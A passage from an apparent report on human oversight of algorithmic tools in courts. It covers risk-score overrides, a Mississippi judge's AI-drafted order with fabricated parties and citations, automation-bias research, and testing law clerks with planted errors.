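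A strict ceiling on overrides could also make officers' discretion harder to detect. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues warn that officers who can't override a score might manipulate it instead, for example by rating a doubtful item more harshly, or might supervise low-risk people more closely than their risk level warrants. They conclude that agencies should keep overrides but use them sparingly. Their argument is persuasive because overrides leave a record that someone can study, whereas a manipulated rating looks like any other entry.

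### What officers may know that the score does not

The argument for letting officers adjust risk scores is that a short list of items can't cover everything that matters about a person. Orton and colleagues give the example of someone with a high score who is physically incapacitated. Any sensible officer would lower that person's risk level, but a tool built on past cases may have no item for incapacity. An officer may also learn in an interview that a defendant has just lost the home where he was going to live, or that he missed a court date because he was in the hospital.

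Officers may also change a risk level for reasons unrelated to prediction. *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2023) examined 15,744 people in Quebec and found that overrides were rare and confined to a few combinations of circumstances. It suggests that officers override when the predicted risk does not match how they think the person needs to be managed. Such an override may be useful even if it makes the level a worse prediction, but a judge who reads the adjusted level as a forecast will be misled.

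Officers' knowledge could improve predictions in some cases even though overrides make them worse on average. To test this, researchers would need to compare overrides made for different reasons. If officers' knowledge does help, overrides based on facts missing from the score, such as a serious illness, should predict better than those based on the criminal record, which the score already includes. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten leave this comparison to future research. It would help if officers recorded the new fact and their own risk estimate before seeing the score, so that they could not invent a reason afterwards.

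An experiment could also separate how well officers predict reoffending from how supervision affects it. Officers would propose overrides as usual, but in borderline cases only a random half would take effect. If people whose proposed increase in supervision was not applied reoffended more than others with the same score, the officers knew something relevant that the score did not include. Comparing the two halves would show whether the extra supervision prevented crimes. The test is harder for bail because detained defendants cannot miss court, so it would work best for choices between conditions of release.

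Researchers would need a separate test to learn whether officers catch scoring errors. A second officer could score the same person from the original record and a recording of the interview, without seeing the first score. Experts would settle any differences between the two scores, and researchers could then count how many errors the first officer finds on rechecking and how many a colleague finds.

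An officer can tell the court what she knows about a defendant without changing the risk score. For example, if a defendant with a high score can no longer walk, the officer can report that to the judge and both lawyers alongside the original score. They can then weigh or dispute that fact, which they couldn't do if they received only an adjusted risk level.

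## Can law clerks catch errors in AI-drafted orders?

To check an AI-drafted order, a law clerk has to compare it with the cases it cites, the statute and the court's own file. This exposes invented cases more reliably than misdescribed cases or omitted arguments. The best-documented failure is a July 2025 order by a federal judge in Mississippi, who said it became public before anyone had finished this comparison.

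### From research to docket

Practice varies between judges, but a written order in an American court often goes through these steps:

1. A law clerk reads the parties' briefs and evidence and researches the law. She should confirm that each case she plans to rely on exists and that no later court has overruled it.
2. She writes a draft and compares it with the file.
3. She or a colleague runs a citation check on the draft.
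4. In some chambers (a judge's own office and staff), a second clerk reads it.
5. The judge reads the draft, changes it and signs it.
6. Someone enters the order on the docket, the court's official record of a case, and should confirm that it is the version the judge approved.

The parties then read the order, and the losing side has a good reason to look for mistakes.

A citation checker enters each reference's volume and page number in a legal database and confirms that the case that comes up has the right name, court and year. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, described how this exposes a fake. A brief had cited a nonexistent case against China Southern Airlines, and the citation led to a different case. The brief also named a real judge as a member of the panel that supposedly decided it, so the reference looked convincing to anyone who didn't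 look it up. A more thorough checker also opens each case to confirm that it contains the quoted words and supports the point.

Chambers can use a language model during research or drafting, and sometimes during the citation check itself. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi said that his chambers' citation-checking software includes AI and that his law clerks verify its results.

### The order of July 20, 2025

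Mississippi's House Bill 1193, passed in 2025, restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public schools and colleges. Teachers, students, parents and organizations sued that June. On July 20, Wingate blocked the law with a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that lasts until a court can hear fuller argument.

Wingate (2025) later explained in a letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool that writes answers to questions, to compile public information from the docket for the order. Every draft opinion in his chambers normally goes through several levels of review, including a citation check, but this early draft went onto the docket by mistake before it was reviewed.

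The Fifth Circuit later listed many errors in the order. According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties and two defendants whom nobody had sued in those roles. It attributed four phrases to the law that are not in its text, including "critical race theory." It cited declarations (sworn written statements) from four people who do not appear in the record. It also claimed without evidence that three colleges or universities had already canceled DEI programs because of the law. The false plaintiffs included the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026).

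Software that only looks up case citations would have missed most of these errors. A clerk could have found them, probably in less than an hour, by comparing the parties with the complaint, searching the statute for the four phrases, and looking on the docket for the declarations. The state's lawyers needed only two days to read the order and file a motion pointing out the errors.

### The replacement order

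On July 23, Wingate's chambers replaced the original order on the docket with a corrected version, still dated July 20. The state asked him to restore the original to the record. He refused on August 1, citing a court's power to correct clerical mistakes and oversights, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. In his letter, he wrote that by "clerical" he meant a failure to confirm some information, not a flaw in the legal reasoning.

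That description may fit the wrong party names, which have little to do with whether the law is constitutional. It fits the declarations and the canceled programs much less well, because they were supposed to be evidence of harm. Someone seeking a temporary restraining order generally has to show that they will suffer serious harm without it.

The corrected order also contained an error. It cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court. Mississippi Today reporters wrote on News From The States that they searched for the case in July 2025 and could not find it, though they allowed that the citation might simply be wrong. In August, Wingate granted a preliminary injunction blocking selected sections of the law statewide until the lawsuit ends. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi's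 *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025) incorporated the restraining order by reference, so the questionable citation became part of a second ruling weeks after reporters had publicly challenged it.

Wingate said the first set of errors occurred because a draft was posted instead of the final opinion. If the replacement was that final opinion and had gone through the usual citation check, the check missed a case that doesn't exist. If his chambers repaired the faulty draft in the day after the state's motion, they may have skipped the check again. His letter doesn't make clear which happened. Stricter filing rules could address skipped checks, but a check that misses invented cases needs to be improved.

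### Wingate's letter and the second-clerk rule

On October 6, 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate and another federal judge about errors in their orders. Wingate replied on October 21 through the director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. He called the root cause of the errors in his order "a lapse in human oversight" and described two new safeguards. A second law clerk now independently reviews every draft opinion, order and memorandum decision before Wingate sees it. His chambers also prints every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attaches the copies to the final draft.

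The replacement order came three months before this letter, and the injunction came two months before. Wingate wrote that he had acted "immediately," but he gave no date and did not connect the new rule to either ruling. The invented case in those rulings is therefore not evidence that review by a second clerk fails.

The letter does not mention *Cousins* or require clerks to tell the judge or the second reviewer when they have used AI. The federal judiciary's interim guidance appeared eleven days after the faulty order. It instructs users to verify everything AI produces, but a second clerk can't use it to identify which drafts need the closest reading.

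### What the Fifth Circuit decided

The state appealed the injunction. Before the hearing, the appeals judges told the lawyers to be ready to discuss whether another judge should take over the case, MyJoyOnline reports. At the hearing on August 31, 2026, Judge Jerry Smith asked how the court could be confident that the false names and statements had not affected Wingate's reasoning, according to Legal Tech Monitor (2026). The hearing also revealed that the corrected order cited a nonexistent case, and that citation had stood for 13 months. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a hostile commentary on a conservative site, includes the passage of the opinion on this point among its long extracts.

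In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, decided on October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and sent the case to a different trial judge. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction. It relied on Wingate's own explanation of how the errors arose. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which contains the outcome.

When deciding whether to reassign a case, the appeals court considers whether the judge would have substantial difficulty setting aside mistaken findings, whether a change of judge would protect public respect for the courts, and whether that benefit outweighs the burden of starting again (quoted in National Law Review, 2026). It reassigned this case, emphasizing on the first point that Wingate had removed the invented facts without explaining why his order should stand without them.

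The court vacated Wingate's injunction only partly because of AI. It also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent and had barely considered the state's arguments, so it might well have vacated the injunction even if the citations had been perfect.

Its point about the deleted facts still matters for any court that finds false evidence in an order it has already issued. A law clerk can delete the false declarations in minutes, but only the judge can decide whether the remaining evidence justifies the same result, and the parties need to see the reasons. A new judge also means more delay for the plaintiffs. The state can enforce the law once the deadline to request a rehearing has passed or the court has refused one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026).

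Wingate had also removed the original order from public view. He said that people without lawyers might otherwise cite it in later cases, and that the clerk's office would keep a copy. The appeals judges could read it on the docket only because the state had attached it to a later motion. It would be better to mark a faulty order as withdrawn and leave it on the docket, so that people can study what went wrong without relying on the order.

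### Which check was missing in other cases

The other federal judge was Julien Neals of New Jersey. On the same day as Wingate, he withdrew an opinion that misstated case outcomes and contained fake quotations from judicial opinions, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. Both judges told Grassley that their staff had used AI and that the orders had not gone through the usual review.

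Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an Oklahoma state judge who did his own research. He told an investigator from the state's Bureau of Investigation that he had used ChatGPT and that an order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist.

The parties supplied the citations in *Campos v. Munoz*, the March 2026 California decision that reprimanded a trial judge. Saxena reports that a San Diego County judge told a Stanford conference the ruling put judges on notice that they risk discipline if they sign AI-generated work without checking it.

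| Order | Where the errors came from | What was false | Missing check | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wingate, original | A law clerk's use of Perplexity | Parties, declarations, phrases from the law | The usual chambers review, skipped | The parties |
| Wingate, replacement | Unexplained | One nonexistent case | A successful search for the case | Reporters, then the appeals court |
| Neals | Staff use of AI | Case outcomes and quotations | The usual chambers review, skipped | Lawyers in the case |
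| Oklahoma | The judge's use of ChatGPT | Two nonexistent cases | A search for each case before filing | Unclear |
| *Campos v. Munoz* | The parties | Citations | The judge's check before signing | The appeals court |

Judges Neals and Wingate needed a way to keep unchecked drafts off the docket. For example, whoever files orders could refuse any without a reviewer's signature. Both judges already had review procedures, so a new rule telling clerks to check drafts would have added little.

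The Oklahoma judge handled the research and writing as well as the decision. A law clerk could have found both false citations in a few minutes, but only if he had a clerk and asked her to check the order. A judge without clerks could ask another judge's staff or a central office to look up the citations, which takes legal training but no knowledge of the case.

The California case shows a gap in rules that cover only the court's own use of AI. If a judge adopts a party's citations, a hallucination can enter an order even if nobody at the court used AI. According to a law professor at the Stanford conference, lawyers have filed fabricated citations in federal courts at least 1,000 times. A clerk therefore has to check everything in an order, including text from a lawyer.

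### What a second clerk adds

Suppose a judge's draft orders contain 100 false citations over several years, and each of two clerks, working alone, would miss 20 percent of them. The first clerk catches 80. If the second clerk's misses are unrelated to the first's, she misses 20 percent of the remaining 20, so 4 get past both clerks.

Two clerks are likely to miss some of the same errors. They may use the same software, or the second clerk may skim a passage because she trusts the colleague who checked it first. If each clerk misses 20 of 100 false citations, and the second misses 60 percent of those the first missed, 12 get past both. That is three times as many as if their errors were independent.

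| | Misses independent | Misses overlap |
|---|---|---|
| First clerk misses | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Second clerk misses, of those 20 | 4 (20%) | 12 (60%) |
| Second clerk misses, of the other 80 | 16 (20%) | 8 (10%) |
| Second clerk's total misses | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Get past both clerks | 4% | 12% |

The second clerk performs equally well in both columns, missing 20 citations in each. A court that tested the clerks separately would find a 20 percent miss rate for each and might wrongly expect a combined rate of 4 percent. To find the actual combined rate, it would have to give both clerks the same drafts and compare which errors each one missed.

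When clerks tend to miss the same errors, a judge can also underestimate how many remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many turn up in both of two separate catches, and a judge could do the same with two clerks' lists of false citations, multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the number of citations on both. Suppose there are 100 false citations and each clerk finds 80. If the clerks' misses are independent, 64 citations are on both lists and the estimate is 100. The lists contain 96 different citations between them, so the judge would correctly conclude that 4 remain. If the clerks tend to miss the same citations and 72 are on both lists, the estimate falls to about 89. The lists then contain 88 different citations, so the judge would think that only one remained when there were really 12.

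A second clerk can't catch errors in an order that neither clerk reviews. If one draft in twenty goes straight to the docket, about 5 of the 100 false citations reach it unreviewed. Even if the clerks' misses are independent, they would miss about 4 more in the remaining drafts, for a total of about 9. In this example, reviewing every draft would prevent more errors than lowering the clerks' combined miss rate from 4 percent, even to zero.

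Wingate's printing rule depends less on a clerk's attention, because nobody can print a case that does not exist, and the gap shows when someone compares the printouts with the list of citations. The rule would have exposed *Cousins* in the replacement order, but it might not have done so in the injunction, which incorporated the earlier order by reference, unless the clerk also printed the cases cited in that earlier order. The rule should therefore cover every document that an order incorporates. Clerks should also print the complaint, the statute and the declarations, because most of the errors in Wingate's first order were not about cases.

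Printing cases is quick, but a full independent review can take hours, and the second clerk has her own work. Wingate applies both safeguards to every draft, so he doesn't need to know which ones involved AI, but this takes a lot of staff time. A judge with fewer clerks could require printouts for every order and reserve the full second review for orders drafted with AI or likely to affect many people. Clerks would then have to disclose their use of AI, and some might hide it to avoid the extra review.

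### Errors that a citation check does not find

A basic citation check confirms only that a case exists. Some of the errors in Neals's opinion could have passed it, because an accurate citation can come with a false quotation or a false account of the outcome. In *United States v. Johnson-Ferris*, which the San Diego judge also described, a lawyer's AI tool cited real cases but invented quotations from them. The federal appeals court reprimanded the lawyer, vacated the result and gave the defendant a new lawyer. Searching each case for the quoted words would expose invented quotations, but clerks have to open every case to do it.

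A misdescribed case takes longer to catch. Suppose a draft cites a real decision for the rule that a school may not restrict what teachers say in class, when the decision concerned only what they say outside school. The name, date and quotation may all be correct. A clerk has to read enough of the opinion to understand what the court decided, and a Westlaw printout doesn't help unless someone reads it that closely. A second clerk who reads only the quoted page could easily miss the error.

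Checking citations won't reveal that a draft omits an argument. In his opinion, Smith criticized Wingate for accepting the plaintiffs' claims while barely considering the state's arguments. It is unclear whether the judge, the clerk or Perplexity was responsible, and Smith wrote that it was perhaps charitable to blame the AI. A language model could produce a draft with the same fault but no incorrect citations if a clerk gave it only one side's brief or asked it to justify a result.

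A clerk can find arguments that a draft omits by starting with the briefs. Before reading the draft, she could list each side's main arguments and the authorities they cite, then note where the draft answers each one. This takes much longer than checking citations, and it won't reveal an argument or a case that neither side raised.

### Why known incidents give no failure rate

We can't determine from these five orders how often law clerks miss AI errors. The public never hears about an invented case that a clerk deletes before the judge signs, or about an error that everyone misses, including the lawyers. The known incidents are only those in which an error got through and someone outside the chambers found it. We could see the same five incidents if clerks had missed 5 of 10 false citations or 5 of 10,000.

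The known incidents also overrepresent the errors that outsiders can find most easily. A reporter can search for *Cousins*, and a defendant notices when an order names the wrong parties, but few people would notice that a draft overstated what a real case decided. The incidents therefore probably overstate the share of AI errors that are invented cases and understate the share that are bad summaries.

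Lawyers are also less likely to catch errors in ordinary cases than in a constitutional lawsuit with a state attorney general on one side. Panelists at the Stanford conference described state courts where three-quarters of litigants appear without a lawyer. A tenant who loses an eviction case may have no access to a legal database and no reason to suspect that a citation in the judge's order is false.

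A court could collect the missing numbers itself. Law clerks could log each false citation or misstatement they find before filing, and note whether the draft involved AI. Lawyers from outside the chambers could then recheck a random sample of issued orders against the cases and the record. The log would show how many errors clerks catch, and the sample would give an estimate of how many they miss.

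## Why do trained reviewers miss errors, and what helps?

A law clerk who knows the law, has the file open and is free to reject a draft can still approve a citation to a case that does not exist. Experiments in medicine, education and public administration suggest several causes, which need different remedies. For instance, giving a clerk more time does not help if she is afraid to correct her judge. Few of these experiments involved courts, so they show ways that review can fail without establishing how often it fails in court.

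### Accepting the machine's answer

Researchers can detect automation bias by giving people the same wrong answer and changing only its supposed source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* with teachers in Greece, more than 1,300 of them according to PsyPost. Each teacher graded student work that came with a deliberately wrong score, attributed at random to an AI system or a human colleague. The researchers then measured how far the teacher's revised mark was from an objective rating.

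When the suggested score was too harsh, teachers left an error 22 percent larger if they believed the score came from AI rather than a colleague. For example, if they left an error of 5 points in a colleague's score, they would leave about 6 in the AI's. When the score was too lenient, believing it came from AI made no significant difference. Teachers grade work every day, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. If court staff behave the same way, they would be worst at correcting risk scores that are too high, which can keep people in jail unnecessarily.

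Doctors can also be misled by AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced the radiologists' accuracy, whatever their level of experience. Green cites research in which police followed an algorithm's incorrect advice even though their task was to oversee the algorithm and they were not required to follow it.

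Other experiments find that people resist AI advice more than they defer to it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with one from the general public. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI system, and could then change their answer. The rate of automation bias was 9.0 percent in one sample and 3.9 percent in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. But the experiment tested only errors of commission, so it did not measure how often reviewers fail to notice what a tool has left out.

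Differences between tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. Judges' frequent overrides of risk scores are therefore weak evidence of how clerks treat drafts.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

In experiments about evaluating teachers, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for automation bias and selective adherence, the habit of following only advice that fits one's beliefs. In the first experiment, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The researchers found no evidence that the algorithm group followed the prediction more often, which would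 have indicated automation bias.

The second experiment repeated the comparison and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow the advice when it predicted low performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. They did so to a similar degree whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person, so replacing the algorithm with a human adviser would not have solved the problem.

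*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar result from criminal justice. Participants in an experiment by Green and Chen went along with an algorithm more when it predicted a high risk of reoffending for Black defendants or a low risk for white defendants.

A reviewer's average performance can hide this pattern. Suppose an officer corrects 80 percent of the scores that are too high for white defendants and 40 percent of those that are too high for Black defendants. If the two groups are the same size, her overall rate is 60 percent, and she may seem somewhat careless with everyone. To detect the difference, a court would have to give officers files that contain the same error and differ only in the defendant's apparent race. The pattern might not hold among court staff, particularly those who know that researchers have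 found racial bias in such decisions. But in the Virginia study, judges' departures from a tool's advice lengthened Black defendants' sentences, so courts have reason to check.

### When errors are rare

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer flags 70 percent of the wrong outputs and 5 percent of the correct ones. She catches 14 errors and misses 6. She also flags 49 of the 980 correct outputs, so only 14 of her 63 flags, or 22 percent, are justified.

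If the provider improves the tool so that only 5 outputs are wrong, the same reviewer catches 3.5 errors on average and misses 1.5. She still raises about 50 false alarms, so only about one flag in fifteen is justified. This gives her colleagues more reason to ignore her flags, even though she is as skilled as before.

She may respond by flagging less. EDPS notes that people who supervise automated systems tend to become less vigilant over time when failures are rare. The last column of the table assumes she now flags only 40 percent of wrong outputs and 1 percent of right ones.

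| Per 1,000 outputs | 20 wrong | 5 wrong | 5 wrong, less vigilant reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 14 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Errors missed | 6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| False alarms | 49 | 50 | 10 |
| Flags that are justified | 22% | 7% | 17% |

The less vigilant reviewer looks better to her colleagues because a larger share of her flags are justified, but she misses twice as many errors. Fewer errors still get through with the improved tool than with the old one, but the court loses a third of the improvement.

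Overall accuracy is an even worse measure. With 5 wrong outputs in 1,000, someone who approves everything without reading it is right 99.5 percent of the time. The vigilant reviewer is right only about 95 percent of the time because of her false alarms. Williams avoids this problem by counting correct outputs accepted and errors caught separately.

### Too little time and no feedback

Time pressure makes people rely more on a tool's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted decisions in pathology, found that the AI's prediction influenced participants' final judgments more when they were short of time. More experienced participants relied on it less, which protects them from wrong advice but may also make them reject correct advice.

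Some review tasks leave almost no time to think. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or learning where the system was weak. The workshops were small and examined how participants experienced the task, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

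A law clerk with ten minutes to check 25 citations has 24 seconds for each. She could confirm in that time that a case exists, but not read enough of it to tell whether the draft describes it correctly. If the court can't give her more time, it should say which checks she must complete, so that the judge knows which ones nobody has done.

Reviewers also rarely learn about their mistakes. If a clerk approves a draft that misdescribes a case and the losing party doesn't notice, she has no reason to read the next one differently. Her confidence is a poor substitute for feedback. In the pathology experiment, participants' reliance on the AI increased with their confidence in their decisions.

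### Contradicting a superior

A clerk may notice an error and still say nothing, particularly if her judge told her to use the tool or she knows the judge wants to issue the order that day. The judge also controls her job and her reference.

A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which EDPS summarizes, provides indirect evidence of this kind of pressure. In field experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals, some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implied.

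Managers can also discourage corrections directly. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

Holding reviewers accountable can help. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research showing that social accountability reduces automation bias, and suggests this matters for highly visible experts, such as elected judges. A law clerk answers mainly to her judge, so accountability could make her more careful or more obedient, depending on what the judge rewards.

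A second reviewer may be just as reluctant to contradict the first. EDPS distinguishes having a second person review the first person's decision from having two people assess the same output without seeing each other's conclusions. The second method suits a junior clerk paired with a senior one, because the junior clerk has to record her view before she knows whether it contradicts her colleague's. The court should keep both records, because otherwise the senior clerk could tell her to change hers.

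### Why awareness of bias is not enough

The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this does not ensure unbiased review. A clerk can know that people trust machines too much and still skim a draft at the end of a long day. Psychologists mostly treat automation bias as a problem of attention, and its causes include fatigue, workload, task complexity and screen design.

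Providers control only some of these causes. The company that sells a drafting tool can change its interface and instructions, but the court decides how many drafts each clerk has to check. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will merely display a notice. They interpret Article 14's requirement of effective oversight to mean that providers must take measures that make the bias less likely. Article 26 requires courts and other deployers to support their overseers, and in their reading this extends the awareness duty to deployers for the causes they control.

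This reading is sensible but hard to enforce. If a clerk approves a draft that misstates a precedent, she may have trusted the tool too much, or she may have read the precedent carefully and misunderstood it, as she might have with a colleague's draft. Her decision alone does not show which happened. Researchers usually establish a bias by comparing many decisions, and re-creating a court's review process as an experiment would be expensive.

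Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect legal cases to depend on expert testimony about the conditions of the review. An expert could examine the warnings the clerk received and the time stamps on her decisions. If she approved a 40-page draft after 90 seconds, the expert could tell from the record that she could not have reviewed it properly, but not why she failed to.

To call a decision biased, a court must also know what the correct decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that no standard outside legal procedure can establish whether a judicial decision is correct. An appeals court can reverse a judgment, but an appeal is itself a legal procedure. Their argument is strongest for questions such as whether a sentence is fair. It is much weaker for many of the errors that court staff check for, because whether a cited case exists is a matter of fact.

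They also warn that measures against automation bias could make people reject too much correct advice. The West Point experiment suggests this danger is realistic. Lawmakers might still accept it to keep humans making the decisions, but it would harm defendants whose correct low scores officers override.

### Training and explanations

Some officials clearly need more training. According to EDPS, judges and police in Spain's Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a tool that predicts severe violence against intimate partners. They were reportedly unsure how to use its scores in their decisions and sometimes followed its recommendations without critically evaluating them.

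The content of the training seems to matter. EDPS cites research showing that people are less prone to automation bias if they see a system fail during training. It recommends showing staff examples of wrong recommendations and teaching them how to respond. A preprint by Puppart and Aru, listed as further reading in *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, reports that a short AI literacy course did not reduce over-reliance. A general course can explain that language models invent cases, but a clerk probably learns more by trying to find an invented case in a draft from the tool she uses. New York's mandatory training for all court employees could include such exercises, though a court would have to test staff afterwards to learn whether they helped.

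Explanations from the tool have mixed effects, and can make a bad recommendation more convincing. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions, some with recommendations from a machine-learning system. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often.

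More encouragingly, a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which EDPS also describes, found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is difficult, the explanation is simple, and people have an incentive, such as money, to get the answer right. The two findings are compatible if explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make checking easier. If a draft order contains only the claim that a precedent "strongly supports" the ruling, a clerk has nothing to check. A link to the relevant paragraph of the precedent would let her compare it with the draft in a minute. The list of nine factors on a Public Safety Assessment report also makes checking easier.

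### Deciding before seeing the output

A reviewer who forms her own view first has something to compare with the tool's answer. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, nearly all of whom had never worked or studied in the field of justice. Each participant read three criminal cases with seven witness statements that pointed toward guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third.

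One group judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment. The other saw the assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave a final judgment. In the third case, the AI's assessment was wrong, and 66.2 percent of those who had not yet seen it judged correctly, compared with 36.8 percent of those who had.

The advantage largely disappeared once the first group saw the AI's assessment too. When the researchers asked them to confirm or change it, only 43.2 percent gave the correct answer, compared with 34.2 percent of the group that saw the AI first. The difference was not statistically significant. Judging correctly first did not reliably protect people from the wrong advice that followed.

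However, only 25 of the 150 participants endorsed the AI's wrong answer, and 58 gave the correct one. The remaining 67 must have chosen "medium," the only other option, so the wrong advice seems to have left more people undecided than it persuaded. A judge with the same doubt might add a condition of release that she would otherwise have considered unnecessary.

The AI also helped when it was right. Among participants who saw its assessment first, 63.2 percent judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35.1 percent of those who judged without it. Reviewers who never looked at the output would lose this benefit.

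Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which people did better when they made their own judgment before seeing the AI's. In one, by Buçinca and colleagues, participants looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a dish. Those who chose before seeing a wrong AI answer performed better and followed it less often, though they still showed some automation bias. In the other, by Green and Chen, participants estimated the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who made an estimate before seeing the algorithm's and then revised it were the most accurate.

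Agudo and colleagues justify using lay people by citing research in which lay people and professionals behaved alike. That may not hold for every task, since experience reduced reliance on AI in the pathology experiment.

Deciding before seeing the AI's output takes little extra time in a bail hearing. A judge could read the file, write down a provisional decision, and then open the risk report. If she changed her mind, she would record which fact in the report persuaded her. The court could use these notes to track how often scores change decisions and in which direction, though a wrong score could still influence her. Deciding first takes much longer with AI-drafted orders, because a clerk who works out the full legal answer before reading the draft has done most of the work the tool was supposed to save. She could instead list the issues and main authorities first, which takes less time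 but only helps her notice when the draft omits something on her list.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the Greek experiment, says in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested." Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to assess it. An auditor can use a checklist to check, for example, whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap, but a court could meet every item without knowing whether its staff catch any errors. The auditor can instead give overseers a set of outputs that includes some errors and count how many of the errors they catch. This costs more and requires people who know how to design experiments.

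Airport security offers a model. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of bags at unpredictable intervals, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed each one. The planted threats keep screeners alert and give them the feedback that law clerks mostly lack. The screeners' employer also gets a record of how many they detect.

A court could adapt this by adding known errors to copies of AI drafts from closed cases and mixing them with unaltered drafts. Planting errors in live drafts would risk putting a false citation on the docket. The tester should list every planted error and check the unaltered drafts for genuine mistakes, so that a clerk who finds one isn't marked as having raised a false alarm.

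The invented results below show why the court should count each type of error separately. The last column gives a 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well.

| Planted error | Planted | Caught | Catch rate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 40 | 38 | 95% | 83–99% |
| Misdescribed case | 40 | 24 | 60% | 45–74% |
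| Omitted argument | 40 | 12 | 30% | 18–45% |

The overall catch rate of 62 percent understates how often clerks catch fake citations and greatly overstates how often they catch omissions. This court could rely on its clerks to find nonexistent cases, but it would need another safeguard against omitted arguments or would have to stop using the tool for contested motions. Smaller tests give less precise estimates. If a clerk catches 8 of 10 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49 to 94 percent.

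The planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones, because people who expect many errors look harder. If 2 percent of a tool's citations are false, a test with 40 fakes needs 2,000 citations, or 80 drafts with 25 citations each. One clerk could hardly review that many on top of her normal work, but eight clerks could each review ten over several months. The result would then describe the court's review procedure rather than any one clerk, and the court needs to know how well that procedure works before relying on it.

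The court could use the design of the Greek experiment to learn whether clerks trust AI too much or miss errors regardless of who wrote the draft. It would tell half the clerks, chosen at random, that a colleague wrote a draft and the other half that AI did. If both groups missed the same share of errors, warnings about automation bias would probably achieve little, and the court should look at workload or legal training instead. This comparison also avoids the difficulty of proving bias from a single decision.

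The court should decide before the test what catch rate it will accept. If a tool misdescribes 100 cases a year and clerks catch 60 percent, 40 errors reach the judge. Langer and colleagues note that it is unclear how often to repeat such tests, for instance whether to do so after each update or change of staff. A new version of a drafting tool may make fewer errors but write more convincingly, so an old catch rate could be misleading.

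Clerks may resent the test or fear for their jobs, especially if a judge uses the scores to decide whom to keep. The EDPS warns against blaming overseers for failures caused by poor procedures or badly designed tools. A court would probably learn more by giving each clerk her results privately and using the combined figures to decide how much time, training and help reviewers need.

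## Should a court-wide body oversee the tools instead?

A court that plants errors in old drafts to test its law clerks needs someone to design the test, keep the results and act on them. Individual judges and clerks rarely have the time or authority to do this. Several researchers would therefore make an institution, rather than the person handling each case, mainly responsible for overseeing AI in courts. An institution can detect problems that no judge could find in a single file, but often only after they have affected someone's case. It also needs research staff, which New York's court committee on AI lacks.

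### From the judge to the institution

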